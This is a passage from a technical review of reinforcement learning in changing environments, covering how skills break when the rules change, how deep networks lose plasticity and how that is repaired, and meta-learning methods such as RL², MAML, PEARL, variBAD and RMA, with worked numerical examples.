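None of these methods corrects old records for changes in the environment. HIRO corrects the goal in a record but keeps the final state, which may be behind a new wall. HAC's records show that state as reachable until a test fails, and Liu and Jing explicitly assume a fixed environment.

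The effect on a skill depends on what has changed:

| Change | Effect on existing skills | What the agent must relearn |
|---|---|---|
| The goal moves | They work as before | Which skill to choose |
| Some paths become costly | They reach the same places but may take poor routes | The expected reward of each skill, and perhaps some skills |
| One passage closes | Those that use it fail | Those skills and the choices that relied on them |
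| The floor becomes slippery everywhere | All of them have different results | All skills and choices |

If one hallway closes in Sutton and colleagues' four-rooms environment, the two options that lead to it become useless and the other six work almost as before. Klissarov and colleagues describe a door-opening skill that fails when a door sticks and needs an unusual push. An agent that can also choose single actions may still find that push, but an agent limited to its skills cannot.

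The environment can also change while a skill is running. Sutton and colleagues let the agent drop a skill whenever switching has a higher value than continuing. With fixed skills and correct values, this never does worse than finishing every skill. After a change, the values are out of date, so the agent may keep following a blocked route until it learns new values. If the agent is still learning its skills, unrestricted interruption can shorten every skill to a single step.

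Committing to a skill until it ends can lower the total reward even in a fixed environment where moves have random results. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives a grid example with a reward of −1 per step. An agent that commits to its skills in both training and execution earns −12. The same agent earns −11 if it can choose again at every step, and −8 if its higher level also trains to choose at every step.

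Reusing skills saves data when the environment's transitions stay the same and the agent uses the skills often enough to make up for the data needed to learn them. Manenti and Iannelli trained an agent to reach one tile in a grid and then moved the target to another room. The agent needed about 6,816 episodes to learn the new task, 21% fewer than the 8,620 for an agent that started from scratch. But it had already trained for 5,000 episodes on the first target. If that training had no other use, the agent would have to learn three new targets, saving 1,804 episodes on each, to make up for it.

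These savings shrink if the change breaks some of the skills. *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026) reports its strongest transfer results for tasks with the same transition rules, and concludes that an agent must revise its set of options when those rules change.

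## Neural networks that lose the ability to learn

An agent can revise a skill after its environment changes only if its network can still learn from new data. Many networks lose this ability, called plasticity, after long training. This can happen even in an environment that never changes, because a deep agent changes its own training data as it learns.

### Change that the agent makes

A deep agent's data and targets both shift as it learns, even in a fixed MDP. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so its true value is 100. A network that starts with an estimate of 0 gets a first target of 1. Once it has learned that and the target network refreshes, the target becomes 1.99, then 2.97, and comes within 1 of the true value only after 459 refreshes. If the environment then halves the reward, the true value drops to 50, and the target takes another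 390 refreshes to come within 1 of it. The network therefore has to follow changes in the environment in addition to the shifts that come from its own learning.

The shifting targets seem to do more damage than the shifting data. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the number of inactive units in an image classifier jumped each time the researchers reshuffled the labels during training, but fell when the labels stayed fixed. When they trained a DQN on a fixed set of recorded games, so that its policy no longer affected its data, the number still rose. It fell only when they also fixed the targets.

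### Measuring the loss

A network has lost plasticity if it does worse on the later tasks in a series of equally hard ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, built such a series from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, after 250 passes through 1,200 training images. The 1,000 kinds of object they used give about half a million possible pairs. Networks trained in the standard way classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they were at best slightly better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

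In another test the network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100, with all the earlier images still available. Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network retrained from scratch at each stage. The continually trained network did better up to 40 kinds. At 100 kinds its accuracy was 5% lower, although both had trained on the same images.

In one study, researchers used PPO to train a simulated ant to move forwards. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2. Over 100 runs, standard PPO learned to walk before the first change and then did worse and worse. The collapse also happened without a changing environment. When the researchers kept the friction constant for 50 million steps, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was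 failing in every episode. Such experiments usually stop after about 3 million steps, which is too early to see the collapse.

An agent's score is an imperfect measure of plasticity, because an agent that behaves badly also collects poor data. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) test the network directly. They add a random offset between −1 and 1 to each of its current predictions, train it briefly to predict the shifted values, and measure plasticity as the fraction of the error that this training removes. The error starts at about 0.5, so a network that reduces it to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8.

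### What happens inside the network

Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompany the loss.

A network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The common ReLU unit outputs this sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the sum is negative for every input, the unit always outputs 0, and small changes to its weights have no effect on its output. Gradient descent changes weights in proportion to their effect on the error, so it stops updating this unit's weights. In a series of 800 tasks with scrambled images of digits, up to 25% of the units became inactive in this way.

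The average size of the weights grows steadily. Large weights tend to make the error very sensitive to weight changes in some directions and barely sensitive in others. The step size has to be small enough for the sensitive directions, so learning in the others is slow.

**Shrinking rank.** The units in a layer become more alike. To measure this, the researchers record the outputs of a layer for many inputs as a matrix and compute its singular values, which give the strength of each independent pattern in the outputs. If $p_k$ is the share of the total held by the $k$-th singular value, the effective rank is

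$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern holds 97% of the total strength and the other three hold 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18, and the layer does little more than one unit could.

The optimiser can worsen the loss of plasticity. Adam, the usual choice in deep reinforcement learning, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. By default, the first average covers roughly the last 10 steps and the second the last 1,000. If gradients suddenly become much larger, the first average adjusts sooner, and within a dozen steps the updates are more than six times their normal size. If both averages cover the same number of steps, the ratio cannot exceed 1. Dohare and colleagues set both to about 100 steps, and the ant performed much better but still lost plasticity.

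### The primacy bias

Earlier work had found the same problem in agents that use replay buffers. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a simulated robot collect 100 data points, then updated its networks 100,000 times on them before resuming normal training. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million further steps. They called this tendency to overfit early experience the primacy bias.

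A second experiment showed that the fault was in the network, not its data. An agent that made 9 updates per step performed badly, but when Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, the new agent learned quickly.

This suggested repairing the network by periodically reinitialising some or all of its layers while keeping the replay buffer. On robot-control tasks, these resets raised the average score from 501 to 656 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that trains an actor and critics from a replay buffer. The score drops sharply after each reset but, in the examples shown, recovers within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful.

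*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) linked such failures to inactive units. Units that became inactive in a DQN mostly stayed that way, and more updates per step produced more inactive units. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that agents that cycled through a series of Atari games lost the ability to learn good policies.

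### Forgetting is a different failure

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. It happens because tasks share weights. For example, an agent might estimate the value of a room as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where room P has inputs $(1,1)$ and value 2, and room Q has inputs $(1,0)$ and value 0. If both weights are 1, the estimate for P is right and the estimate for Q is 1 too high. Training on Q alone lowers $w_1$ to 0, which corrects the estimate for Q but reduces the estimate for P from 2 to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would fit both rooms, but training on Q can't raise $w_2$ because Q's second input is 0.

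A table with a separate entry for each room does not have this problem, unless two tasks give the same room different values. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained Q-learning tables to reach one goal and then another. The amount of forgetting varied widely, and the similarity of the two tasks had no statistically significant effect of its own.

Forgetting and loss of plasticity (the ability to learn) can occur separately. Removing the inactive units from a DQN during training did not hurt its performance, because its skill was in the remaining units. An agent can therefore keep what it knows while losing much of its capacity to learn more. Resetting a network to random weights restores its ability to learn but erases what it learned. PPO on the ant with constant friction had both failures, since it forgot a good way of walking and could not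 learn one again.

The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples into the training data. Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025) point out in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* that the store of examples has to grow with the number of tasks, and that keeping old data may raise privacy concerns in areas such as health care.

### What a replay buffer keeps

A replay buffer protects against forgetting by keeping old data, and this becomes a disadvantage when the rules change. Suppose the corridor robot trains on its last 10,000 trips, all made before the swap. After $n$ more trips, $n$ of the records are new. A network that fits the buffer estimates the success rates as

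$$\text{A: } 0.8 - 0.4\,\frac{n}{10{,}000}, \qquad \text{B: } 0.4 + 0.4\,\frac{n}{10{,}000}.$$

They are equal at $n = 5{,}000$. The robot prefers the wrong corridor until half the buffer is new, which takes 500,000 trips with a buffer of a million. With a constant step size of 0.1, it changed its preference after 23 trips.

Resetting the network does not help here, because the new network relearns the old rules from the same buffer. Nikishin and colleagues tested resets in environments with fixed rules, where old transitions stay valid. *Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) tested them in six environments that change during the run, for example when a car's engine weakens. In all six, an agent whose estimates gradually decay towards a neutral value earned more reward than one with periodic resets.

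PPO keeps no large buffer, so it avoids stale records. It had the highest average return in three of the six environments but failed to learn one of the others. It also has less protection against forgetting, and its weights can still hold outdated knowledge.

### Repairs and how they work

A full reset removes all the accumulated damage, along with everything the network has learned. It is practical only with a large buffer to relearn from. PPO keeps very little data, so it would have to start over after a full reset. *AltNet* (2025) describes a variant that trains several networks and resets one at a time to reduce the drop in performance.

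**Continual backpropagation.** Dohare and colleagues reset only the least useful units, a few at a time. They score a unit by its output $h$ and its outgoing weights $w_k$, with the running average

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|.$$

A unit scores 0 if it is always off or if its outgoing weights are all zero. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not affect the rest of the network until training changes those outgoing weights. Because the new unit's score also starts at zero, the algorithm does not replace it for a set number of updates. At a replacement rate of 0.00001 per update, the algorithm replaces one unit about every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

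On the 5,000th pair of ImageNet objects, a network trained this way reached its best accuracy in 10 passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a new network, so it had kept something useful from the earlier tasks. On the ant with changing friction, it lost little or no plasticity, but it also needed a small penalty on large weights, and the results depended on the replacement rate. The score is also specific to the type of unit. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) uses tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Units with outputs near either end hardly respond to changes in their weights, so the paper redefines the score to favour units far from the ends.

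ReDo, the recycling method from *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, periodically resets every unit whose average output is below a set fraction of the layer's average, typically a tenth. With ReDo, DQN benefited from more updates per environment step instead of collapsing in performance.

**Regularisation.** L2 regularisation pulls every weight towards zero at each update, which stops weights from growing. On the ant, a pull strong enough to prevent the collapse also kept the agent at a mediocre policy. Shrink and Perturb adds small random noise, which can reactivate dead units. L2 Init adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ to the error, which pulls the weights $\theta$ towards their initial values $\theta_0$ instead of zero, since the network could learn well from there. Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning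 via Dynamical Isometry*, note that this may be a handicap if the good solutions are far from the starting point.

**Normalisation.** Layer normalisation takes the weighted sums in a layer for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Some of the results are then positive, so it is hard for every ReLU unit in the layer to output zero. However, doubling the incoming weights no longer changes the output, but it halves the gradient, so a step of gradient descent changes the weights' direction only a quarter as much. Growing weights therefore slow learning without visibly changing the predictions. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), an image classifier with layer normalisation still lost plasticity, while one that also had L2 regularisation did not. Another method periodically rescales the weights to their original size.

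### How the repairs compare

In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) argue that fully resetting single units causes abrupt changes that can destabilise an agent. Their method, CPR, instead moves each unit's weights slightly towards fresh random values. By default, a unit of average usefulness or less moves 1.5% of the way at each reset, and one that is 10% more useful than average moves 0.5%.

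In one experiment, PPO trained on a version of the ant for 400 million steps, with the friction changing every 20 million. A run counted as collapsed if the return fell by at least 8,000 and stayed down for 4 million steps. CPR was the only method with no collapse in any of 15 runs. When the threshold was lowered to 4,000, plain Adam and all the methods that fully reset units collapsed in more than 40% of runs. The policy network had only 32 units per layer, whereas Dohare and colleagues used 256 and found in their image experiments that small networks lose the most plasticity. Collecting more data per update also delayed the collapse of plain Adam. The experiment is therefore a harsh test, and it may exaggerate how much the methods would differ in larger systems.

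McCutcheon and colleagues also ran agents through a series of robot-arm tasks and a series of miniature Atari games. The table gives the final returns from five runs of each:

| Method | Robot-arm tasks | Miniature Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.200 | 52.3 |
| ReGraMa (resets units with small gradients) | 0.155 | 15.0 |
| Shrink and Perturb | 0.150 | 3.3 |
| ReDo | 0.137 | 11.5 |
| Continual backpropagation | 0.100 | 5.8 |
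| No repair | 0.145 | 1.9 |

The "no repair" agent in the robot-arm column used Muon, a newer optimiser than Adam. With Adam and no repair, the agent reached 0.167, more than with any of the older repairs. Over the whole of training, agents with the older repairs did better than both agents without repair, so their advantage had shrunk or disappeared by the end.

The ranking of repairs changes from one study to the next. Dohare and colleagues found that continual backpropagation did better than ReDo on the ant, though they called the comparison preliminary. Rosseau and colleagues favour a method that keeps the singular values of each weight matrix close to 1. They tested it over 1.2 billion steps of miniature Atari games, randomly reordering the agent's input channels at every switch. Plain PPO gradually stopped learning, while their method matched or beat the other repairs. In both studies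 the researchers' own method did best, and no independent group has yet compared all the repairs on the same tasks with equal tuning.

Combining repairs can also work worse than using one alone. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC on three robot tasks with noisy observations. Averaged over the tasks, resets alone outperformed resets with layer normalisation at every noise level, and their advantage over plain SAC grew as the noise increased.

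### Disagreement about the cause

*AltNet* states that the precise cause of plasticity loss remains unknown. None of the three symptoms explains every case. Dohare and colleagues found that Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made plasticity loss worse without worsening any of the three symptoms. Weight growth is the weakest candidate. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), weights grew on image tasks whether or not the network lost plasticity. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) suggests that weight size may mislead because inactive units receive no gradient and their weights stop growing, so a badly damaged network can have small weights.

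*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* argues that plasticity loss has several independent causes, so a network can still fail from one after another is completely removed. This would explain why repairs that target a single symptom work on some tasks and not on others.

Other researchers look for a common cause. Rosseau and colleagues argue that networks lose the ability to learn when gradient descent can no longer move their outputs equally well in all directions. Suppose a step removes all of the error in the easiest direction but only 1% in the hardest. Halving the error in the hardest direction then takes 69 steps, because a larger step would overshoot in the easiest. Dead units, large weights and low rank can all create such an imbalance. Keeping all the singular values near 1 limits it, but controlling only the average of their squares does not, since squares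 of 1.9 and 0.1 also average 1. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) also traces the problem to a spectrum, but to that of the error's curvature.

Another suspected cause in reinforcement learning is divergence of the value estimates. Because of bootstrapping, one overestimate can lead to larger ones. On one of Bordne and Biedenkapp's tasks, SAC's estimates diverged under heavy noise and training never recovered. On another they did not diverge, and the repairs made less difference. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that, for SAC in noisy environments, preventing this divergence matters more than preventing overfitting to early data. The two problems are hard to separate, since fitting very large targets is itself a cause of severe plasticity loss. For PPO, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy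 Reinforcement Learning*, find that the amount of random noise in its actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses.

It is also unclear how much of this loss would occur in an environment that drifts. Most of the experiments switch abruptly between tasks, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that the loss is much less of a problem when tasks change gradually. Dohare and colleagues had also found the loss under slow change, in a small prediction problem where one input bit flipped at a time, but their network had only five hidden units. Even in a gradually changing environment, an agent would still cause changes of its own, and those were enough to ruin the ant's performance on a floor with constant friction.

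## Meta-learning: training an agent to adapt

Even a deep agent whose network keeps its plasticity often needs thousands of episodes to learn a task, and the environment may change again after only a few. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent does most of its learning in advance, by training on many different environments until it can adapt to a new one within a few episodes.

### The problem

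The method assumes a probability distribution $p(M)$ over MDPs, usually called tasks. They share the same states and actions but differ in their transition or reward rules. In each round of training, the algorithm draws a task $M$, lets the agent interact with it for $n$ episodes of $H$ steps, and adjusts the agent's weights $\theta$ to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{nH} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\Big].$$

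The agent does not see which task it has, but its actions can depend on everything that has happened so far in the $n$ episodes. After training, researchers test it on new tasks from the same distribution.

Suppose that in half of all buildings a robot delivers 80% of parcels successfully through corridor A and 40% through corridor B, and in the other half the rates are reversed. A robot that always takes the same corridor averages 60% across buildings. A robot that switches after a failure and stays after a success averages 60% on its first trip and 68% on its second. With more trips a good learner approaches 80%, so training on the total reward favours the robot that adapts.

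### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

The best possible agent for this problem is the solution of a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, describe it as an MDP whose state is a pair $(s,b)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state and $b$ is the agent's belief about which task it has. The chance of reaching $s'$ is the average over the tasks the agent considers possible:

$$\sum_M b(M)\,P_M(s'|s,a).$$

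Bayes' rule then updates the belief, as in any partially observable MDP, except that the hidden part here, the task, stays fixed.

A policy that is optimal in this larger MDP explores only when the expected later gain from the information outweighs the expected immediate loss. Suppose corridor A is known to succeed 80% of the time, and a new corridor C either always works or never does, with equal probability. With $n$ trips left, trying C gives 0.5 expected successes on the first trip and 0.9 on each later one, since the robot stays with C if it works and returns to A if it does not. The expected total is $0.5 + 0.9(n-1)$, compared with $0.8n$ for staying with A, so trying C is worthwhile only if more than four trips remain.

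Zintgraf and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can compute this policy for most interesting problems. The designer usually does not know how to write down the possible transition and reward rules. Updating the belief exactly is often intractable. Planning over beliefs is often intractable too, as in other partially observable MDPs. An unknown MDP with only 10 states and 5 actions has 450 free transition probabilities and 50 average rewards, so a belief about it is a distribution over 500 numbers.

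A common shortcut is posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to MDPs. The agent draws one task from its belief, follows the best policy for that task for an episode, updates the belief and draws again. This can waste a lot of time. In a small grid with a hidden goal, a Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells one after another until it finds the goal, and by its second episode it does as well as an agent that was told where the goal is. Posterior sampling needs six episodes to do as well, because it picks one possible cell, walks straight to it, and may cross the same cells again on the next attempt.

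### A memory that does the learning

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) avoids computing beliefs by training a recurrent network to adapt. At each step the network receives the state, its last action, the resulting reward and a signal for whether the episode has ended. Its memory carries over between episodes of the same task and resets for each new task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the $n$ episodes of each task. After training, the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts only through its memory.

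The network's way of learning comes from training, so Duan and colleagues compared it with methods that people had designed for the same problems. Each of the 50 actions in the bandit problems had a success rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. The random MDPs had 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode.

| Problem | Total reward of RL² | Best designed method |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 10 tries | 6.8 | 6.6 |
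| Bandit, 500 tries | 438.9 | 463.7 |
| Random MDP, 10 episodes | 156.2 | 150.2 |
| Random MDP, 100 episodes | 1,913.7 | 1,973.9 |

RL² did better than hand-designed methods when time was short and worse when it was long. On the bandit with 500 tries, the best hand-designed method was the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal for bandits with discounted rewards. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index's choices, it performed about as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better way of learning than the one reinforcement learning had found.

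### Learned starting weights

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, keep gradient descent as the way of adapting and learn where it should start. Their method, MAML, has two nested updates:

1. For each task $i$ in a batch, the agent collects some episodes with its starting weights $\theta$ and takes a gradient step, $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$, where the loss $L_i$ is minus the return.
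2. It collects new episodes with each $\theta_i'$.
3. It changes $\theta$ to reduce the sum of the losses $L_i(\theta_i')$ after the step.

The best starting point for adaptation can be quite different from the weights that do best on average before it. Suppose there is one weight and two tasks, with losses $5(\theta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. One gradient step solves the first task from any starting point, but covers only a tenth of the distance to the solution of the second. The best starting point is therefore $-1$, where the second task is already solved, even though the loss on the first task is 20 before the step. Training on both tasks together would give a starting point of about 0.82, which leaves a loss of 1.34 on the second task after the step.

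Finn and colleagues tested MAML on a simulated cheetah and a simulated ant, which had to run at a certain speed or in a certain direction. A single gradient step, based on 20 or 40 episodes, let the agents change their speed or direction, and they performed well after two or three. Agents that started from a policy trained on all the tasks together adapted much more slowly, sometimes more slowly than agents that started from random weights.

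### Inferring the hidden context

A third group of methods trains one network to work out which task the agent is in and another to act on the answer. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, call theirs PEARL. An encoder turns the transitions $c_1, \dots, c_N$ that the agent has collected into a distribution over a short vector $z$, which stands for the task:

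$$q(z|c_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \Psi(z|c_n).$$

The agent draws a $z$, acts on it for an episode, and then updates its distribution over $z$. This is a learned form of posterior sampling. The policy receives $z$ as part of its state and can train on everything in the replay buffer, while the encoder trains on recently collected data. On six simulated robot benchmarks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training data than earlier methods.

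The product does not depend on the order of the transitions. This is appropriate for a fixed MDP, but if the rules change while the agent is collecting data, a transition from before the change counts as much as one from after it.

Zintgraf and colleagues' method, variBAD, replaces the single draw of $z$ with the whole distribution. After every step, a recurrent encoder outputs the mean and spread of a task vector, and the policy receives both, so it can act differently when the task is uncertain. The encoder learns to produce output from which a second network can predict all the states and rewards of the episodes, including those still to come. From its third episode in the grid with the hidden goal, variBAD did as well as an agent that knew the goal. The Bayes-optimal agent reached that level one episode earlier.

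All these methods assume that a task stays fixed while the agent adapts to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) lets the task change from one episode to the next. The hidden vector $z$ changes between episodes by a fixed rule $p(z^{i+1}|z^i)$, so each episode is an ordinary MDP related to the one before. The paper's method, LILAC, infers $z$ from each finished episode, and a recurrent network predicts the next $z$ before the new episode starts. Unlike the other methods, LILAC has no separate training phase and learns while the environment is changing.

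Xie and colleagues compared LILAC with SAC, PPO and a method that models hidden states only within an episode. In one of the four environments, a robot arm had to reach an invisible target that moved along a circle between episodes. SAC and PPO settled on an average behaviour, while LILAC earned higher and steadier returns in all four environments. Its results were nearly the same whether the target moved by 0.2 or 0.8 radians, though worse than with a fixed target. A target that moves by the same angle every time is easy to predict, so the experiment does not show how LILAC would cope with irregular changes. LILAC also cannot respond to a change during an episode, because it keeps the predicted $z$ until the episode ends.

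### Tasks that follow one another

Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, extended MAML to changing environments. They treat the environment as a Markov chain of tasks, in which the current task determines the probabilities for the next. MAML adapts on a task and measures the result on the same task. Their version adapts on task $T_i$ and measures the result on task $T_{i+1}$:

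$$\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{T_i}(\theta), \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i L_{T_{i+1}}(\phi)\Big].$$

The agent therefore learns an update that prepares it for the next task, using three gradient steps whose sizes are also learned in training. Each update starts from $\theta$, because continuing from the last adapted weights made training unstable. After training, the agent can face each task only once, so it collects its data with the adapted weights instead of $\theta$. It corrects for the difference with importance sampling, which Foerster and colleagues tried on StarCraft soldiers.

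In the first experiment, two legs of a simulated six-legged robot weakened steadily over seven episodes, from full strength to no force. The agents trained on 12 of the 15 possible pairs of legs, and Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested them on the other three. The meta-learner was worse than the others in the first episode, because training had optimized its starting weights for performance after an update. It caught up within one or two episodes, and by the sixth and seventh it was much better than the rest. An agent that kept training with PPO did no better than one that did not adapt, and sometimes did worse.

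The second experiment, RoboSumo, was a wrestling match between simulated robots with four, six or eight legs, named Ant, Bug and Spider. A robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making its body touch the ground. Each contest had 100 rounds of three episodes, and the opponent moved on to a later, better-trained version of itself after every round. The opponent had practised for 90 episodes between one version and the next, while the agent had three episodes in which to adapt. The table shows the percentage of wins in the last 25 rounds, averaged over the three kinds of opponent:

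| Agent's body | RL² | Continued PPO training | Meta-learned updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24 | 24 | 38 |
| Bug | 36 | 30 | 45 |
| Spider | 38 | 45 | 47 |

The meta-learner had the highest win rate in eight of the nine pairings. In the ninth, Spider against Ant, continued training won 48.0% and the meta-learner 45.3%. The uncertainty in single pairings was large, typically 4 to 10 percentage points either way. The comparison with RL² is also not quite fair, because in training for RoboSumo, RL²'s memory was reset whenever the opponent changed version, so it could not learn how opponents change. In the experiment with failing legs, RL² kept its memory through all seven episodes, and the meta-learner still did better.

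The opponents in these contests improved on a schedule, whatever the agent did. In a further test, both sides adapted to each other. Al-Shedivat and colleagues let 105 agents play 1,000 contests with randomly chosen opponents and rated their skill. The meta-learners had the highest ratings among agents with the same body and type of network. The researchers then made ten copies of each agent and held ten generations of contests, removing the losers and duplicating the winners, and the meta-learners came to dominate the population.

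Two other results show the method's limits. With more than about 50 episodes per round, an agent that continued training with PPO learned to compete with the opponents, while the meta-learner hardly improved because it always takes just three gradient steps from the same starting point. Meta-training failed if the opponent changed too fast, and the meta-learner ended with non-negative rewards only when the opponent made at most four updates between iterations.

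### A virtual world and a walking robot

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, a DeepMind agent that scaled up the idea behind RL². AdA trained for 100 billion steps in XLand, a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. A task consists of a landscape, a goal and hidden rules such as "when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears." The training system chose tasks from a pool of 25 billion, picking those that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA at the time. AdA had up to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and its memory carried over between attempts.

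AdA's score improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 tasks it had not trained on. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players. In one of them, it tried different pairs of objects until it found the pair that worked, and on later attempts it collected that pair more efficiently. With a plain recurrent network as its memory, like the one in RL², the agent did not adapt in this world. Adding attention, which lets the network look up particular past moments, recovered most of the performance of AdA's transformer.

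AdA adapted to unfamiliar rules, not to changing ones, because the rules stayed the same across all attempts at a task. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, had trained a walking robot in a simulation where the conditions themselves changed in the middle of a run. Friction, load, motor strength and other conditions had a 0.4% chance of changing at each step, or about once every 2.5 seconds. Training of their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, has two phases:

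1. A walking policy learns by reinforcement learning while the simulator gives it the true conditions. An encoder compresses these from 17 numbers to 8.
2. A second network learns to predict the 8 numbers from the last half second of the robot's movements. It can do so because a leg moves differently from what the policy commanded when the ground is slippery or the load is heavy.

The real robot knows nothing about friction or load, so it uses the second network's predictions, which it updates ten times a second.

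In simulations with conditions that changed about once a second, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 76.2% for a robot that received the true conditions. A policy trained to be robust to all conditions without identifying them reached 62.4%, and a method that needed 40,000 samples to adapt reached 41.7%. A real robot then walked over sand, mud and an oily sheet without further training. It got down some outdoor stairs in 70% of attempts, although the simulation had no stairs.

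Later, *LocoFormer* (2025) trained a single policy to walk with a large variety of generated robot bodies. The policy keeps a memory that spans several attempts, and it can adapt in a few seconds to a robot it was not trained on.

### When old experience misleads

RL², AdA and LocoFormer all adapt without changing their weights, which researchers now call in-context reinforcement learning. The context is the experience the network receives as input or holds in memory. Newer methods also train transformers on recorded data, for example on the complete learning histories of other agents, so that the transformer imitates how those agents improved.

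If the task is fixed, more context is almost always useful. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) point out that context can become outdated after a change and useful again if the old conditions return. They define the value of an item in the context as the expected return with it minus the expected return without it, under the present rules. Neither age nor similarity to the present situation determines this value. If the rewards have just switched, a successful run from a minute ago can be the most misleading item in the context.

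An agent that has only trained on fixed tasks may have learned to give old evidence full weight. Suppose a robot trained on the two kinds of building described above and learned to infer the kind perfectly. In a building where A is good, each trip through A raises the robot's log odds that A is the better corridor by 0.33 on average. If the corridors swap at trip 1,000, each further trip lowers the log odds by 0.38. The robot needs about 877 more trips to favor the other corridor, almost as many as the robot that uses plain averages. If some buildings in training had swapped their corridors with a 1% chance before each trip, the robot could have learned to switch after about four failures in a row.

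Average return can hide this weakness. Suppose the corridors swap halfway through 2,000 trips. One robot takes the wrong corridor for the first 500 trips after the swap and the right one on every other trip. Another takes the wrong corridor on a quarter of its trips throughout. Both deliver 70% of their parcels. Run and Ding therefore recommend measuring how quickly an agent recovers after a change, its dynamic regret, and how much out-of-date items in its context reduce its performance. They also propose a test in which the agent receives the same observation with different contexts. Its actions should improve when the context contains better evidence about the current rules. They find that many evaluations still report only performance on new tasks or improvement with longer contexts, and that the field has no common standard for testing adaptation to change.

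### A fixed distribution of tasks

Meta-learning still assumes fixed rules, but it applies that assumption to the distribution of tasks. The Bayes-adaptive MDP is an MDP with fixed rules, so it has a stationary optimal policy. Those rules include the distribution of tasks, and the agent's experience has to come from that distribution. LILAC and the method of Al-Shedivat and colleagues allow the task to change, but the rule by which one task follows another has to stay fixed.

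Even perfect inference can fail in an environment outside the training distribution. Suppose the robot from the two kinds of building enters a flooded one, where corridor A succeeds 30% of the time and corridor B 10%. The robot considers only the two kinds it knows, and neither matches. Frequent failures in A convince it that B is the good corridor, and even more frequent failures in B convince it that A is. It keeps switching forever, taking A on about 62% of its trips and delivering 22% of its parcels. A robot that kept a simple average of each corridor's success rate and explored occasionally would settle on A and deliver nearly 30%.

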